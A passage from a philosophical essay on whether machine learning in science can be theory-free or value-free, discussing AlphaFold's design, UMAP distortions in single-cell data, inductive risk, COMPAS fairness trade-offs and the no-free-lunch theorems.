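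The network combines the alignment with a pair representation, a square table with an entry $z_{ij}$ for every two positions. If $m_{si}$ is the list of numbers that describes position $i$ in sequence $s$, the alignment updates the pair table roughly as follows:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + W\sum_s m_{si}\otimes m_{sj} .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and $W$ holds learned weights. Summing over the related proteins picks out features that occur together at the two positions. So the designers built in the idea that joint variation carries information about structure. The network learns which joint variation matters during training, partly by filling in hidden entries in the alignment. Jumper and colleagues explain that this avoids hardcoding any particular measure of correlation.

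The entries $z_{ij}$ also have to fit a single object in space. For any three residues, the distances must obey the triangle inequality,

$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj} .$$

The designers therefore arranged the updates in triangles, so that the entries for two sides help correct the third. This makes the entries more likely to be consistent but does not guarantee it.

The next stage places the residues in space. It treats three backbone atoms of each residue as a small rigid body with its own rotation and position, which together make up a frame $T_i$. This assumes that the three atoms keep nearly the same arrangement everywhere in the chain. A mechanism called Invariant Point Attention then decides how much each residue should draw on the others. Each residue produces points $q$ and $k$ in its own frame, and the mechanism compares them in shared space through the squared distances

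$$\sum_p \big\lVert T_i q_i^{\,p} - T_j k_j^{\,p} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Turning or moving the whole protein leaves these distances unchanged, so the result does not depend on the molecule's position or orientation. The mechanism also gives more weight to residues whose points lie close together, which builds in the expectation that neighbours in space matter most.

Chemistry enters through the training objective. The main loss lines up the predicted structure with the true one on each residue's frame in turn, and measures how far every atom is from its proper place. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

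$$L = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\big(c,\ \lVert T_k^{-1}x_i - \hat{T}_k^{-1}\hat{x}_i\rVert\big),$$

where hats mark the true structure, $K$ and $N$ count frames and atoms, and $c$ caps the penalty for any one atom. Because every frame has an orientation, a residue that faces the wrong way makes the rest of the protein look misplaced. The loss also penalizes mirror images. Reflecting a protein preserves every distance between its atoms, so a loss made only of distances could not tell the two apart, but in nature they are different molecules.

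The designers waited until the last phase of training to add another loss term, which discourages impossible bond lengths and angles where one residue joins the next. Until then the network could break the chain, because enforcing the links would have made it harder to correct one part without disturbing the others. A standard physics program enforces the exact geometry after the prediction. Jumper and colleagues found that this step removed distracting errors but didn't improve accuracy.

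So AlphaFold's design does include a conception of its target, contrary to Boge's general description of deep learning. In Pietsch's terms, some of its theory is internal. But the alignment relies on evolutionary biology and the bond terms on chemistry, while the triangle inequality is general geometry and not specific to proteins. The design includes no law that derives a protein's fold from its sequence. Jumper and colleagues emphasize how little they imposed by hand, noting that the network forms hydrogen bonds well without any score for them. Andrews is right that the design is full of theory, but the same paper could also be used to show how much of protein folding a network can learn on its own.

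### From thousands of genes to a flat picture

Andrews uses single-cell transcriptomics as a cautionary case. Biologists in this field measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. They can't visualize thousands of dimensions directly, so they usually compress the data in two steps and plot each cell as a dot.

The first step is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the cells vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Analysts usually keep a few dozen of these directions, on the assumption that large variation is worth keeping. That assumption may fail if a rare cell type differs from the rest in only a few genes.

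The second step is usually t-SNE or a newer method called UMAP. In t-SNE, the similarity of cell $j$ to cell $i$ depends on the distance between their positions $z$ after PCA:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)} .$$

The user controls $\sigma_i$ indirectly, by choosing roughly how many neighbours should count. The program averages the two directions to get $p_{ij}$, gives the cells positions $u$ on the page, and computes a similarity there too:

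$$q_{ij} = \frac{\big(1+\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2\big)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\big(1+\lVert u_k-u_l\rVert^2\big)^{-1}} .$$

It then moves the dots to reduce $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum grows much more when close neighbours end up far apart on the page than when distant cells end up close together. UMAP builds a network of neighbours and arranges it on the page by a similar method. *Improved visualization of high-dimensional data using the distance-of-distance transformation* compares the dots in both methods to particles that attract their neighbours and repel distant points.

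Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested what survives the compression. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data and the 30 nearest in the two-dimensional plot. They compared the lists $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard distance, $1 - |A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, and a distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the plot correlated with those in the full data at 0.4 or less.

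Some of Chari and Pachter's tests used groups whose shape they knew. In data from mouse embryos, they found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which every cell was about equally far from every other. That distance was small in some groups and large in others, but on the page the tight and loose groups were scattered in the same way. Part of this is unavoidable, because four points can't all be equally far apart on a flat page. Chari and Pachter calculate that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions, though that number has to cover any arrangement of points, so real cells may need fewer. In another test, they took points spread evenly through many dimensions and placed them with UMAP coordinates fitted to a single-cell data set. The evenly spread points came out looking like the structure of the cells.

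These distortions can change a scientific conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two different programs. In the full data, both programs mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP plots showed the cells well mixed by one program and unmixed by the other. A biologist who used the plots to choose between the programs would have relied on an artefact.

Andrews goes too far in presenting the workflow as close to malpractice, with results that are "at best uninformative". In a reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) accept that the plots distort distances but object to one of Chari and Pachter's best-known arguments, which used a program that forces cells into the outline of an elephant. On two measures of distance, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause and colleagues reproduced this result,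 then measured how often a cell's neighbours on the page belonged to its own type. They did so over 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but under 62% for the elephant and a plain two-dimensional PCA. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the data, which might have favoured methods that draw clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and found that only t-SNE and UMAP separated them.

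Both groups find that the plots lose most of a cell's exact neighbours, but they disagree about whether that matters if the replacements are usually the same kind of cell. They also report conflicting results on whether neighbours predict cell types worse in the plots than in the full data, though they used partly different data and numbers of neighbours. Andrews's description of t-SNE as a "distance-preserving" method obscures the question of which relations a plot should keep, since t-SNE was never designed to preserve distances. A biologist has to answer that question based on what they want to learn about the cells. The need for that choice supports Andrews's general thesis better than the claim that the workflow is worthless does.

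Biologists have continued to argue about UMAP. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) calls it powerful for exploration but easy to misread. A poster at the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) reported that UMAP preserves large-scale trends, such as cell development, over a reasonable range of settings.

### Whether the thesis is trivial

Pietsch thinks an entirely theory-free science is absurd, but he complains that philosophers have answered the idea with a more or less trivial observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* shows how little it can take for an observation to be theory-laden. Anybody who uses a thermometer reading relies on claims that would undermine the reading if they were false, even if the person has never heard of them. In this sense all observation is theory-laden. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics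 We Train*, stretches the idea further by reading machine learning through the philosopher Martin Heidegger, so that choosing an architecture becomes an "ontological commitment", a decision about how things can appear at all. If "theory" covers this much, it is hard to think of any method, computational or not, that lacks it.

Though trivial, this truth refutes Anderson's claim. But it also creates a problem for the next part of Andrews's argument. If every use of machine learning depends on theory, then the transcriptomics workflow does too, and dependence on theory can't be what separates it from AlphaFold. Andrews can't easily say that AlphaFold has more theory either, because Andrews denies that theoretical support comes in quantities or degrees, while also calling AlphaFold "deeply theory-laden". The remaining difference is that some researchers state their assumptions and others ignore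 or suppress them. Andrews relies on this difference, and it is real, but it concerns how people behave. The argument from induction gives no reason to expect that one group will do better science.

The thesis is more informative when someone names an assumption and says what would go wrong if it were false. AlphaFold, for example, relies on related sequences, and its accuracy drops when there are too few of them. UMAP relies on a measure of distance, and in February 2025 Irizarry had to rerun his own demonstration after making sure that the program treated its input as distances. Pietsch's list is also informative in this way, because a user can check whether the background conditions have changed.

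### What two cases can show

Andrews also claims that ambitious uses of machine learning in science succeed because of the concepts that researchers put into them, and that attempts to do without theory tend to produce poor science. AlphaFold and the transcriptomics workflow are a bad pair for testing this by Mill's method of difference, which requires cases that differ in only one relevant respect, because they differ in almost everything. AlphaFold may have succeeded because its designers could find out when they were wrong. It learned from structures that experimenters had already determined, and outsiders scored it in a blind test, whereas the makers of a UMAP plot usually have no correct picture to compare it with.

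The history of protein prediction is a closer comparison, and it poses a problem for Andrews. Researchers had used physics, chemistry and evolutionary relationships to predict structures for decades. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, difficult proteins remained out of reach, and the large gains came with deep learning in 2018 and 2020. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits the decades of structural biology behind AlphaFold, but writes that the results became "explosive" when its makers added new neural-network methods. Researchers relied on theory both before and after the breakthrough, so theory alone can't explain the jump in accuracy. It may still have been necessary, and data and computing power were also growing.

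The transcriptomics case has a different weakness. Plotting the data in two dimensions distorts distances whether or not the person who draws the plot believes in theory-free science. Stating the assumptions openly would make the plot easier to interpret but wouldn't remove the distortion. To blame the ideal of theory-free science, Andrews needs evidence that it led biologists to trust the plots more than they otherwise would have. The main evidence is that people promote such methods as free of human bias and prior hypotheses. That makes the explanation plausible, but the plots' convenience and visual appeal could have had the same effect.

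Further examples add only a little support for the claim that denying theory tends to cause failure, because critics choose cases where something went wrong. Andrews cites work by Goddard and colleagues, who found that similar methods in neuroscience failed to recover basic features that the researchers already knew. Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses programs said to read personality or political views from faces, and argues that calling them theory-free makes their biases harder to detect. Supporting the general claim would also require a count of the projects whose members ignored theory and did fine. Andrews accepts that most scientific uses of machine learning are routine, saving labour or adding a little accuracy, but doesn't say how many of them involved careful thought about theory.

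Jumper and colleagues ran a more controlled test on AlphaFold itself. They removed parts of the system, compared the results with the full version, and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. This is decent evidence that much of the design was worth including, at least with the number of known structures then available. Some of the built-in geometry may have been less essential than it seemed, since AlphaFold 3 no longer uses residue frames or Invariant Point Attention.

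## The view that values enter along with theory

The assumptions in AlphaFold are claims about proteins, so they can turn out to be true or false. Some philosophers argue that builders also have to make value judgements, about what matters and to whom. Johnson (2024) defends a strong version of this view in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. She claims that even a superhuman engineer with no commercial or selfish motives could not make a value-free algorithm for making or informing decisions about people. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that she cites, 40% of respondents thought that algorithms can make decisions free of human bias, and 58% thought that computer programs will always reflect human bias.

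### From missing evidence to social values

Johnson, like Andrews, starts from the gap between data and conclusions. She calls the assumptions that fill this gap canons of inference. They include the expectation that the future will resemble the past, a preference for simple theories, and the constraints a programmer puts on a learning program.

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that scientists need such canons, but there is disagreement about which ones are legitimate. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to lead towards truth. Under the value-free ideal, scientists may rely on epistemic values when they draw conclusions, but not on ethical, social or political ones, though everyone agrees that social values may influence what scientists choose to study. An engineer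 who follows the ideal may prefer a model because it is simple, but not because its predictions would please a particular political party.

Johnson argues that nobody can keep the two kinds of value apart. She builds on the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list with one she drew from feminist work on science. Longino's list includes novelty, which favours theories that depart from accepted ones, and ontological heterogeneity, which roughly means being willing to recognize many different kinds of things.

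One of Johnson's two arguments is about how people justify their canons. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted theories in other areas, while Longino's canon of novelty favors theories that differ from accepted ones. Feminists who choose novelty have a political reason, since accepted theories have helped sustain the oppression of women. But according to Longino, choosing consistency there means accepting the status quo, which is also a political position. A defender of consistency could appeal to another epistemic value, but would then have to justify that value too. Johnson thinks engineers face the same problem. One engineer might choose a model with a fixed form because it is simple, while another might choose a more flexible model because it can capture more variety. An engineer who is asked why simplicity should take priority will probably have to talk about what the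 program is for.

Her other argument, which she finds more convincing, applies even to researchers who sincerely care only about epistemic values. What counts as the simple option depends on the society they work in, so by choosing it they can bring that society's values into their results. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992. The clinical trials ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on sleep aids and driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have been taking. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. In Johnson's view, the researchers simplified by assuming there was one kind of metabolism, and they took the male kind as standard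 because men were the privileged group.

The Ambien case doesn't quite support a claim about what is possible in principle. The assumption that men and women clear the drug at the same rate was a factual one, and it was false. A researcher who cared only about accuracy had good reason to check it. Johnson could answer that no trial can check every difference between people, so someone has to decide which differences are worth looking for. That seems right, and it explains why the error lasted two decades. But that answer relies on limits of time and money, which are a weaker basis than the nature of simplicity itself.

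### An argument from a theorem

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on cases like Ambien. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, she complained that the usual examples come from practical or politically loaded areas of science, which leaves the argument open to objections. A mathematical theorem would apply in any subject, no matter how careful the scientist was.

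She uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. She infers that accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another unless the scientist assumes something about the problem. Scientists usually justify other epistemic values, such as simplicity, by saying that they lead to accurate theories, but she argues that this justification fails if accuracy can't separate the hypotheses. She proposes non-epistemic values as the natural way to make the choice.

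The last step is the weakest. Social values could fill the gap, but they don't have to, because Dotan's first step leaves the obvious alternative of assuming something about the problem.

### Filling the gap with beliefs

Sterkenburg makes this objection to both philosophers. He adapts an example from John Norton, in which a chemist has seen one sample of a salt and noted the form of its crystals. The chemist also believes Haüy's principle, that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. Write $H$ for the principle and $E$ for the observation. Bayes's theorem gives

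$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} .$$

Suppose the chemist is 95% sure of the principle and thinks the observed form was equally likely whether or not the principle is true. Then $P(E\mid H)=P(E)$, so after a single sample the chemist remains 95% sure of the principle and can be at least 95% sure that all other samples will have the same form. The observation alone could never support that conclusion. It also depends on the principle, which the chemist assumes because they believe it is true of crystals. Similarly, the postal researchers designed their network around local features because they thought digits consist of them.

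Johnson and Dotan could ask what justifies Haüy's principle, and then what justifies that answer. If Hume was right, they would never reach a final justification. Sterkenburg accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that it doesn't help the case for values. If ethical or political values could supply the final justification, they would solve the problem of induction, which nobody thinks they do.

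He also borrows the philosopher Z. B. Ward's distinction between what causes a choice and what justifies it. In the causal sense, every algorithm is trivially value-laden, because somebody had to decide that the project was worth doing. Pietsch made much the same complaint about calling all science theory-laden. A person's motive for a choice can also differ from its justification. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for better health benefits for the elderly in order to make money, but there may still be a good case for the benefits. Similarly, a builder's social or commercial motive for choosing a model doesn't rule out a sound factual reason for the choice.

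Even simplicity can have a purely epistemic justification. *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* distinguishes epistemic values held for their own sake from those useful as a means to something else, and Sterkenburg puts simplicity in the second group. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that a rule that does well on the training data will probably do nearly as well as possible on new data from the same source, but only if the builder limits the range of rules the model can express. The postal researchers gave this reason for using as few free parameters as they could without weakening the network too much.

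But Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are value-free. He concedes that convenience and cost shape every real design, because knowledge of the subject never settles all the details. Besides the error measure, the postal group had to pick a curve for the units and a range for the random starting weights. Several options would probably have given about the same accuracy, so practical considerations decided between them. Theorists also favor the standard assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. Because the stages of building a model are hard to separate, he thinks a system's purpose can plausibly influence even its technical details.

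Sterkenburg's argument about logic is the stronger one. Builders need assumptions because evidence is missing, but it takes a separate argument to show that some of those assumptions are social values. All three philosophers nevertheless expect non-epistemic values in any real system. The distinction between beliefs and values still matters in practice because people correct them in different ways. More trials could show that the dose of Ambien was wrong for women, but not how much drowsiness is acceptable in exchange for a night's sleep.

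### The price of a mistake

Sterkenburg leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest case for values in science. In Richard Rudner's classic 1953 version, no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Johnson's adaptation of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand more confidence in buckles for car seat belts than in buckles for trouser belts. She makes the same point about programs that detect human shapes, where 75% accuracy would be tolerable for switching on office lights but not for stopping a self-driving car.

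A short calculation shows exactly where the values enter. Suppose a program estimates a probability $p$ that some harm will happen unless somebody acts. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss (a false negative), with correct decisions costing nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is better when

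$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} .$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+9)=0.1$, and it makes sense to act on a 10% chance of harm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

People sometimes treat a threshold of 0.5 as neutral, or choose whichever threshold produces the fewest mistakes. Minimising the number of mistakes gives them all the same weight. In cancer screening, this would treat a missed tumour as no worse than an unnecessary follow-up test, which few patients would accept. Evidence can help estimate the consequences of each kind of mistake, such as deaths and needless operations, but deciding how many needless operations are as bad as one death is a value judgement.

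### Reporting probabilities instead of decisions

A scientist can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting $p$ and letting somebody else decide what to do. Philosophers usually credit this reply to Richard Jeffrey, who answered Rudner in 1956, but Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey was more cautious. Jeffrey wrote that the view seems to follow if it is not scientists' job to accept or reject hypotheses, and that it faces "great difficulties".

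Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.3 is the right number, and might be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting anything. Critics reply that real scientists don't have exact probabilities in their heads, so they have to make choices to produce them. Johnson suggests that a program might come closer than a person to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's reply requires.

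The mathematics supports Jeffrey up to a point. Suppose the true probability of some event is $p$, and a program that learns by squared error reports $q$. Its expected error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 ,$$

which is smallest when $q=p$, whatever the consequences of a mistake. The builder could instead put the costs into training by counting errors on the harmful cases nine times. The best report would then be

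$$q=\frac{9p}{1+8p} ,$$

so the program would report 0.5 when the true probability was 0.1. Someone who then acted on anything above 0.5 would make the same decisions as someone who used honest probabilities and a threshold of 0.1. It is therefore possible to keep the costs out of the estimate and put them in the threshold, and there is a good reason to do so, because people with different priorities can then use the same numbers.

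But the calculation assumes that the program can find the right probability for every case. With limited data and a limited model, it will get some wrong, and the builder's choices affect which ones. Someone also has to choose which event's probability the program reports. Johnson points out that most programs in use do more than report probabilities, because their owners want them to sort, label or filter things automatically.

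### COMPAS and the meaning of fairness

The most famous test case for these arguments is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges in the United States use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The company's guide for practitioners places COMPAS in the first of five steps, before anyone interprets the results or makes a plan, so a follower of Jeffrey could say that it only supplies a number. A judge could use the same number to refuse bail or to decide who gets help with staying out of trouble, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each case. Johnson replies that the scores do influence judges' rulings, according to several studies, and often increase sentencing disparities for marginalized groups. If that is right, the company can't leave all responsibility for how the scores are used to the courts.

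In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 defendants with records of who was arrested again within two years. It found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants were more likely to get a low-risk label and then reoffend. Others replied that the scores were fair in another sense, because a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

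Both sides could be right, because the two measures of fairness usually conflict. Suppose a share $b$ of a group reoffends. A program labels some people high-risk, and a share $v$ of those labels are correct. It misses a share $m$ of the people who do reoffend. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly labels high-risk is then

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m) .$$

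If two groups have different values of $b$, a program with the same $v$ and $m$ for both must have different false positive rates, unless its high-risk labels are never wrong.

Suppose the program assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it labels 60% of those who reoffend as high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, it correctly labels 300 of them and wrongly labels 200 of the 500 who don't, or 40%. If 400 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly labels 240 of them and wrongly labels 160 of the 600 who don't, or about 27%. A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more likely to be wrongly labeled in the first group.

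Alexandra Chouldechova and a team led by Jon Kleinberg proved versions of this result in 2016. Kleinberg's team proved it for risk scores themselves, so refusing to turn scores into labels doesn't remove the conflict. Replacing the program with a judge doesn't remove it either, because the result applies to patterns of error, whoever makes them.

Johnson sees the dispute over which measure should win as an argument about inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates think that wrongly labelling a Black defendant does especially serious harm, because the criminal justice system already treats Black people worse. People who defend the program say that judges would probably make more biased decisions without it. She doesn't think that one measure of fairness will suit every case. Johndrow and Lum, for instance, developed a method that gives Black and white defendants the same distribution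 of predicted risk, partly because arrest records reflect biased policing. Johnson doubts that the same rule makes sense for men and women, since women commit less crime. (ProPublica found that COMPAS was harder on women, who were 19.4% more likely than comparable men to get a higher score.)

COMPAS is excellent evidence that calling a predictive model good requires a value judgement, but it gives less support to Johnson's argument from underdetermination. Sterkenburg suggests treating a fairness measure as part of the goal, so that reaching the goal from limited data is a separate problem. The conflict between fairness measures would disappear if a program could predict with certainty who would reoffend. Without that certainty, it would remain even if the program gave every defendant exactly the right probability, so better estimates of the probabilities would not settle which measure to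 choose.

### Criteria that need specifying

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues that widely shared criteria such as accuracy are too vague to guide decisions until someone specifies them, a step Ratti calls value specification. For example, builders may agree that a program should use few computing resources, but they can measure these by elapsed time, the number of arithmetic operations or the number of passes through the training data. A program could rank first on one measure and last on another.

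Predictive performance is vague in the same way. Suppose a program looks for tumours in scans. Its precision, $P$, is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, $R$, is the share of tumours that it finds. A common way to combine them is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R} .$$

Someone has to choose $\beta$, and a larger value gives more weight to recall. If one program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and another has these figures reversed, they tie at 0.64 with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=2$ the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.78, and with $\beta=0.5$ these scores are swapped. So two hospitals that both want the more accurate program could choose different ones because they set $\beta$ differently. Ratti notes that the seriousness of each kind of mistake can determine how to weigh precision against recall, which is the argument from inductive risk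 again.

After specifying their criteria, builders also have to choose between those that conflict. Adding patients from a poorly served area may make a medical data set more representative, but their records may have many gaps. Ratti doesn't think either representativeness or data quality should always take priority.

Ratti also argued, with Termine and Facchini, that engineers can build models without domain theory. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer who knows nothing about tumours can train the program, but somebody still has to decide how much a missed tumour matters.

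In Ratti's view, these decisions give scientists some control over systems whose internal workings they can't follow. But the systems can also affect scientists' priorities. Biologists who study cancer have traditionally wanted to explain its mechanisms. Large learned models are good at sorting tumours into types, but they are too complicated for anyone to use them to explain a mechanism. Ratti argues that biologists who adopt such models therefore come under pressure to put prediction and classification ahead of explanation, even if nobody has decided that explanation matters less.

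### What researchers praise in their own work

Philosophers can show that machine learning researchers must rely on some values, but finding out which ones takes a survey. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, so the researchers could compare the field before and after neural networks became dominant. They labelled the qualities that each of more than 3,500 sentences presented as desirable. Agreement between labellers was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels involve a fair amount of interpretation.

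Birhane's doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), which includes the study, reports 67 values. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalization and efficiency, with novelty sixth. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) quotes a figure from the study's 2021 version, which identified performance as a value in 87% of the papers. Birhane and colleagues also found that highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

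The counts show what influential researchers advertise, which isn't necessarily what their models do. People who design prediction methods unsurprisingly praise good predictions, and Sterkenburg would count accuracy as an epistemic value anyway. Longino recommended novelty as a way to escape theories that had ignored women, whereas a machine learning researcher may claim it mainly to get a paper accepted. This supports her view that the politics of a value depend on its setting, but it also means that we can't determine a value's politics from a tally alone.

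A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), covers computer science in general, not only machine learning. Three researchers read 100 abstracts and settled on ten common values. These again include performance, novelty and efficiency, along with usability, societal implications, and a category for fairness, privacy and ethics.

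The way a field measures performance can also favour some methods and some people over others. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) discusses the ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to classify photographs from a very large collection. A neural network's success there in 2012 led many researchers to switch to neural networks. Dotan and Milli argue that it also led them to judge methods under the conditions that suit neural networks best, with plenty of data and computing power. Other methods often do better with small data sets, so a contest with fewer photographs might have had a different winner. Judging methods this way favours organizations that can afford the computers and collect the data, and it gives little weight to privacy or energy use. Neural networks were better at the task the contest measured, but their victory couldn't show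 that large collections of photographs were the right test.

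## Whether anything can be learned without assumptions

Suppose a program has to learn when a lamp is lit. It gets three yes/no inputs: $x_1$ is 1 if the switch is on, $x_2$ is 1 if the fuse has blown, and $x_3$ is 1 if it is raining. Three inputs allow only eight cases, so we can list everything the program could learn. The training data cover five of the eight cases.

| Case ($x_1x_2x_3$) | Training label | "Output $x_1$" | "Output $x_1$ and not $x_2$" |
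|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | none | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three missing cases could have either label, so $2^3=8$ labellings fit the training data. Whatever the program predicts for these cases, one of the eight labellings agrees with it completely, three differ from it in one case, three in two cases, and one in all three. Its average number of errors is therefore

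$$\frac{1\cdot 0+3\cdot 1+3\cdot 2+1\cdot 3}{8}=1.5,$$

the same as for somebody who tosses a coin.

Both rules in the table fit the training data perfectly, but they give different outputs for 110 and 111, when the switch is on and the fuse has blown. A person would pick the second rule because they know what a fuse does. The program has only columns of 0s and 1s, and nobody turned the switch on with a blown fuse while collecting them. If it is designed to favor short rules, it will pick the first one and be wrong.

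### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that the result for the lamp holds much more generally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, go through several versions. Let $A$ be any learning algorithm, $S$ a training sample that leaves out some cases, and $L_{\overline{S}}$ the share of mistakes on the cases left out. If there are two possible labels, then

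$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{U}}\big[L_{\overline{S}}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $f$ is the true labelling, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which makes every possible labelling equally likely. The theorem applies when error is measured by counting mistakes, and it may not hold for other measures.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, in cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, the analyst tests each method on data kept out of its training and keeps the best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst, and by Wolpert's measure it is just as good. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he similarly argues that if two scientists have the same set of favourite algorithms but arrive at different hypotheses, there is no a priori reason to prefer either hypothesis.

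This conclusion depends heavily on the uniform average. Making all 256 labellings of the lamp equally likely amounts to deciding each label with a separate toss of a fair coin, and the results of five tosses don't help predict the next three. Rao and colleagues pointed this out in 1995, calling it a universe in which learning is impossible. It isn't surprising that no algorithm outperforms the others in such a universe.

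Wolpert knew this, and he denied claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice. He argued that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks some labellings are more likely than others, because without a reason for that view, a different weighting could just as easily favour a rival algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs a reason for the uniform weighting too. Philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating it as the neutral choice, and it isn't clear what it means to assign a probability to a whole learning problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply seems right, and it leaves the claim of equivalence without much support.

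A weaker theorem does not assume that all labellings are equally likely. In the version from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook on statistical learning theory, the training sample covers at most half of the possible cases, and error is measured over all cases, including those in the sample. For every learner, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on it. The proof still averages over labellings. The learner has no information about at least half of the cases and gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average, so such a task exists.

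This theorem proves that no procedure that takes only data and returns conclusions can succeed on every task where some other procedure would. Every such procedure has an inductive bias that makes it fail on some learnable problems. The learner that succeeds on those problems may be trivial, since it can ignore its training data and always output the labelling that happens to be right for that task.

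Some methods are still strictly better than others, though none is best. Gordon Belot studied the prediction of endless sequences and found that for each computable method, another succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations as well. The theorems also don't establish how often the bad cases occur in practice or where the bias should come from, so they give Dotan less support than she wanted for the claim that values have to supply it.

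### Rules that have to be given a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the no-free-lunch theorems describe many standard methods badly. The theorems are about functions from data to conclusions. But many methods also need a second input, which is a class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules to choose from. A basic example is empirical risk minimization, which picks a rule from $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample:

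$$\mathrm{ERM}_{\mathcal{H}}(S)\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} L_S(h).$$

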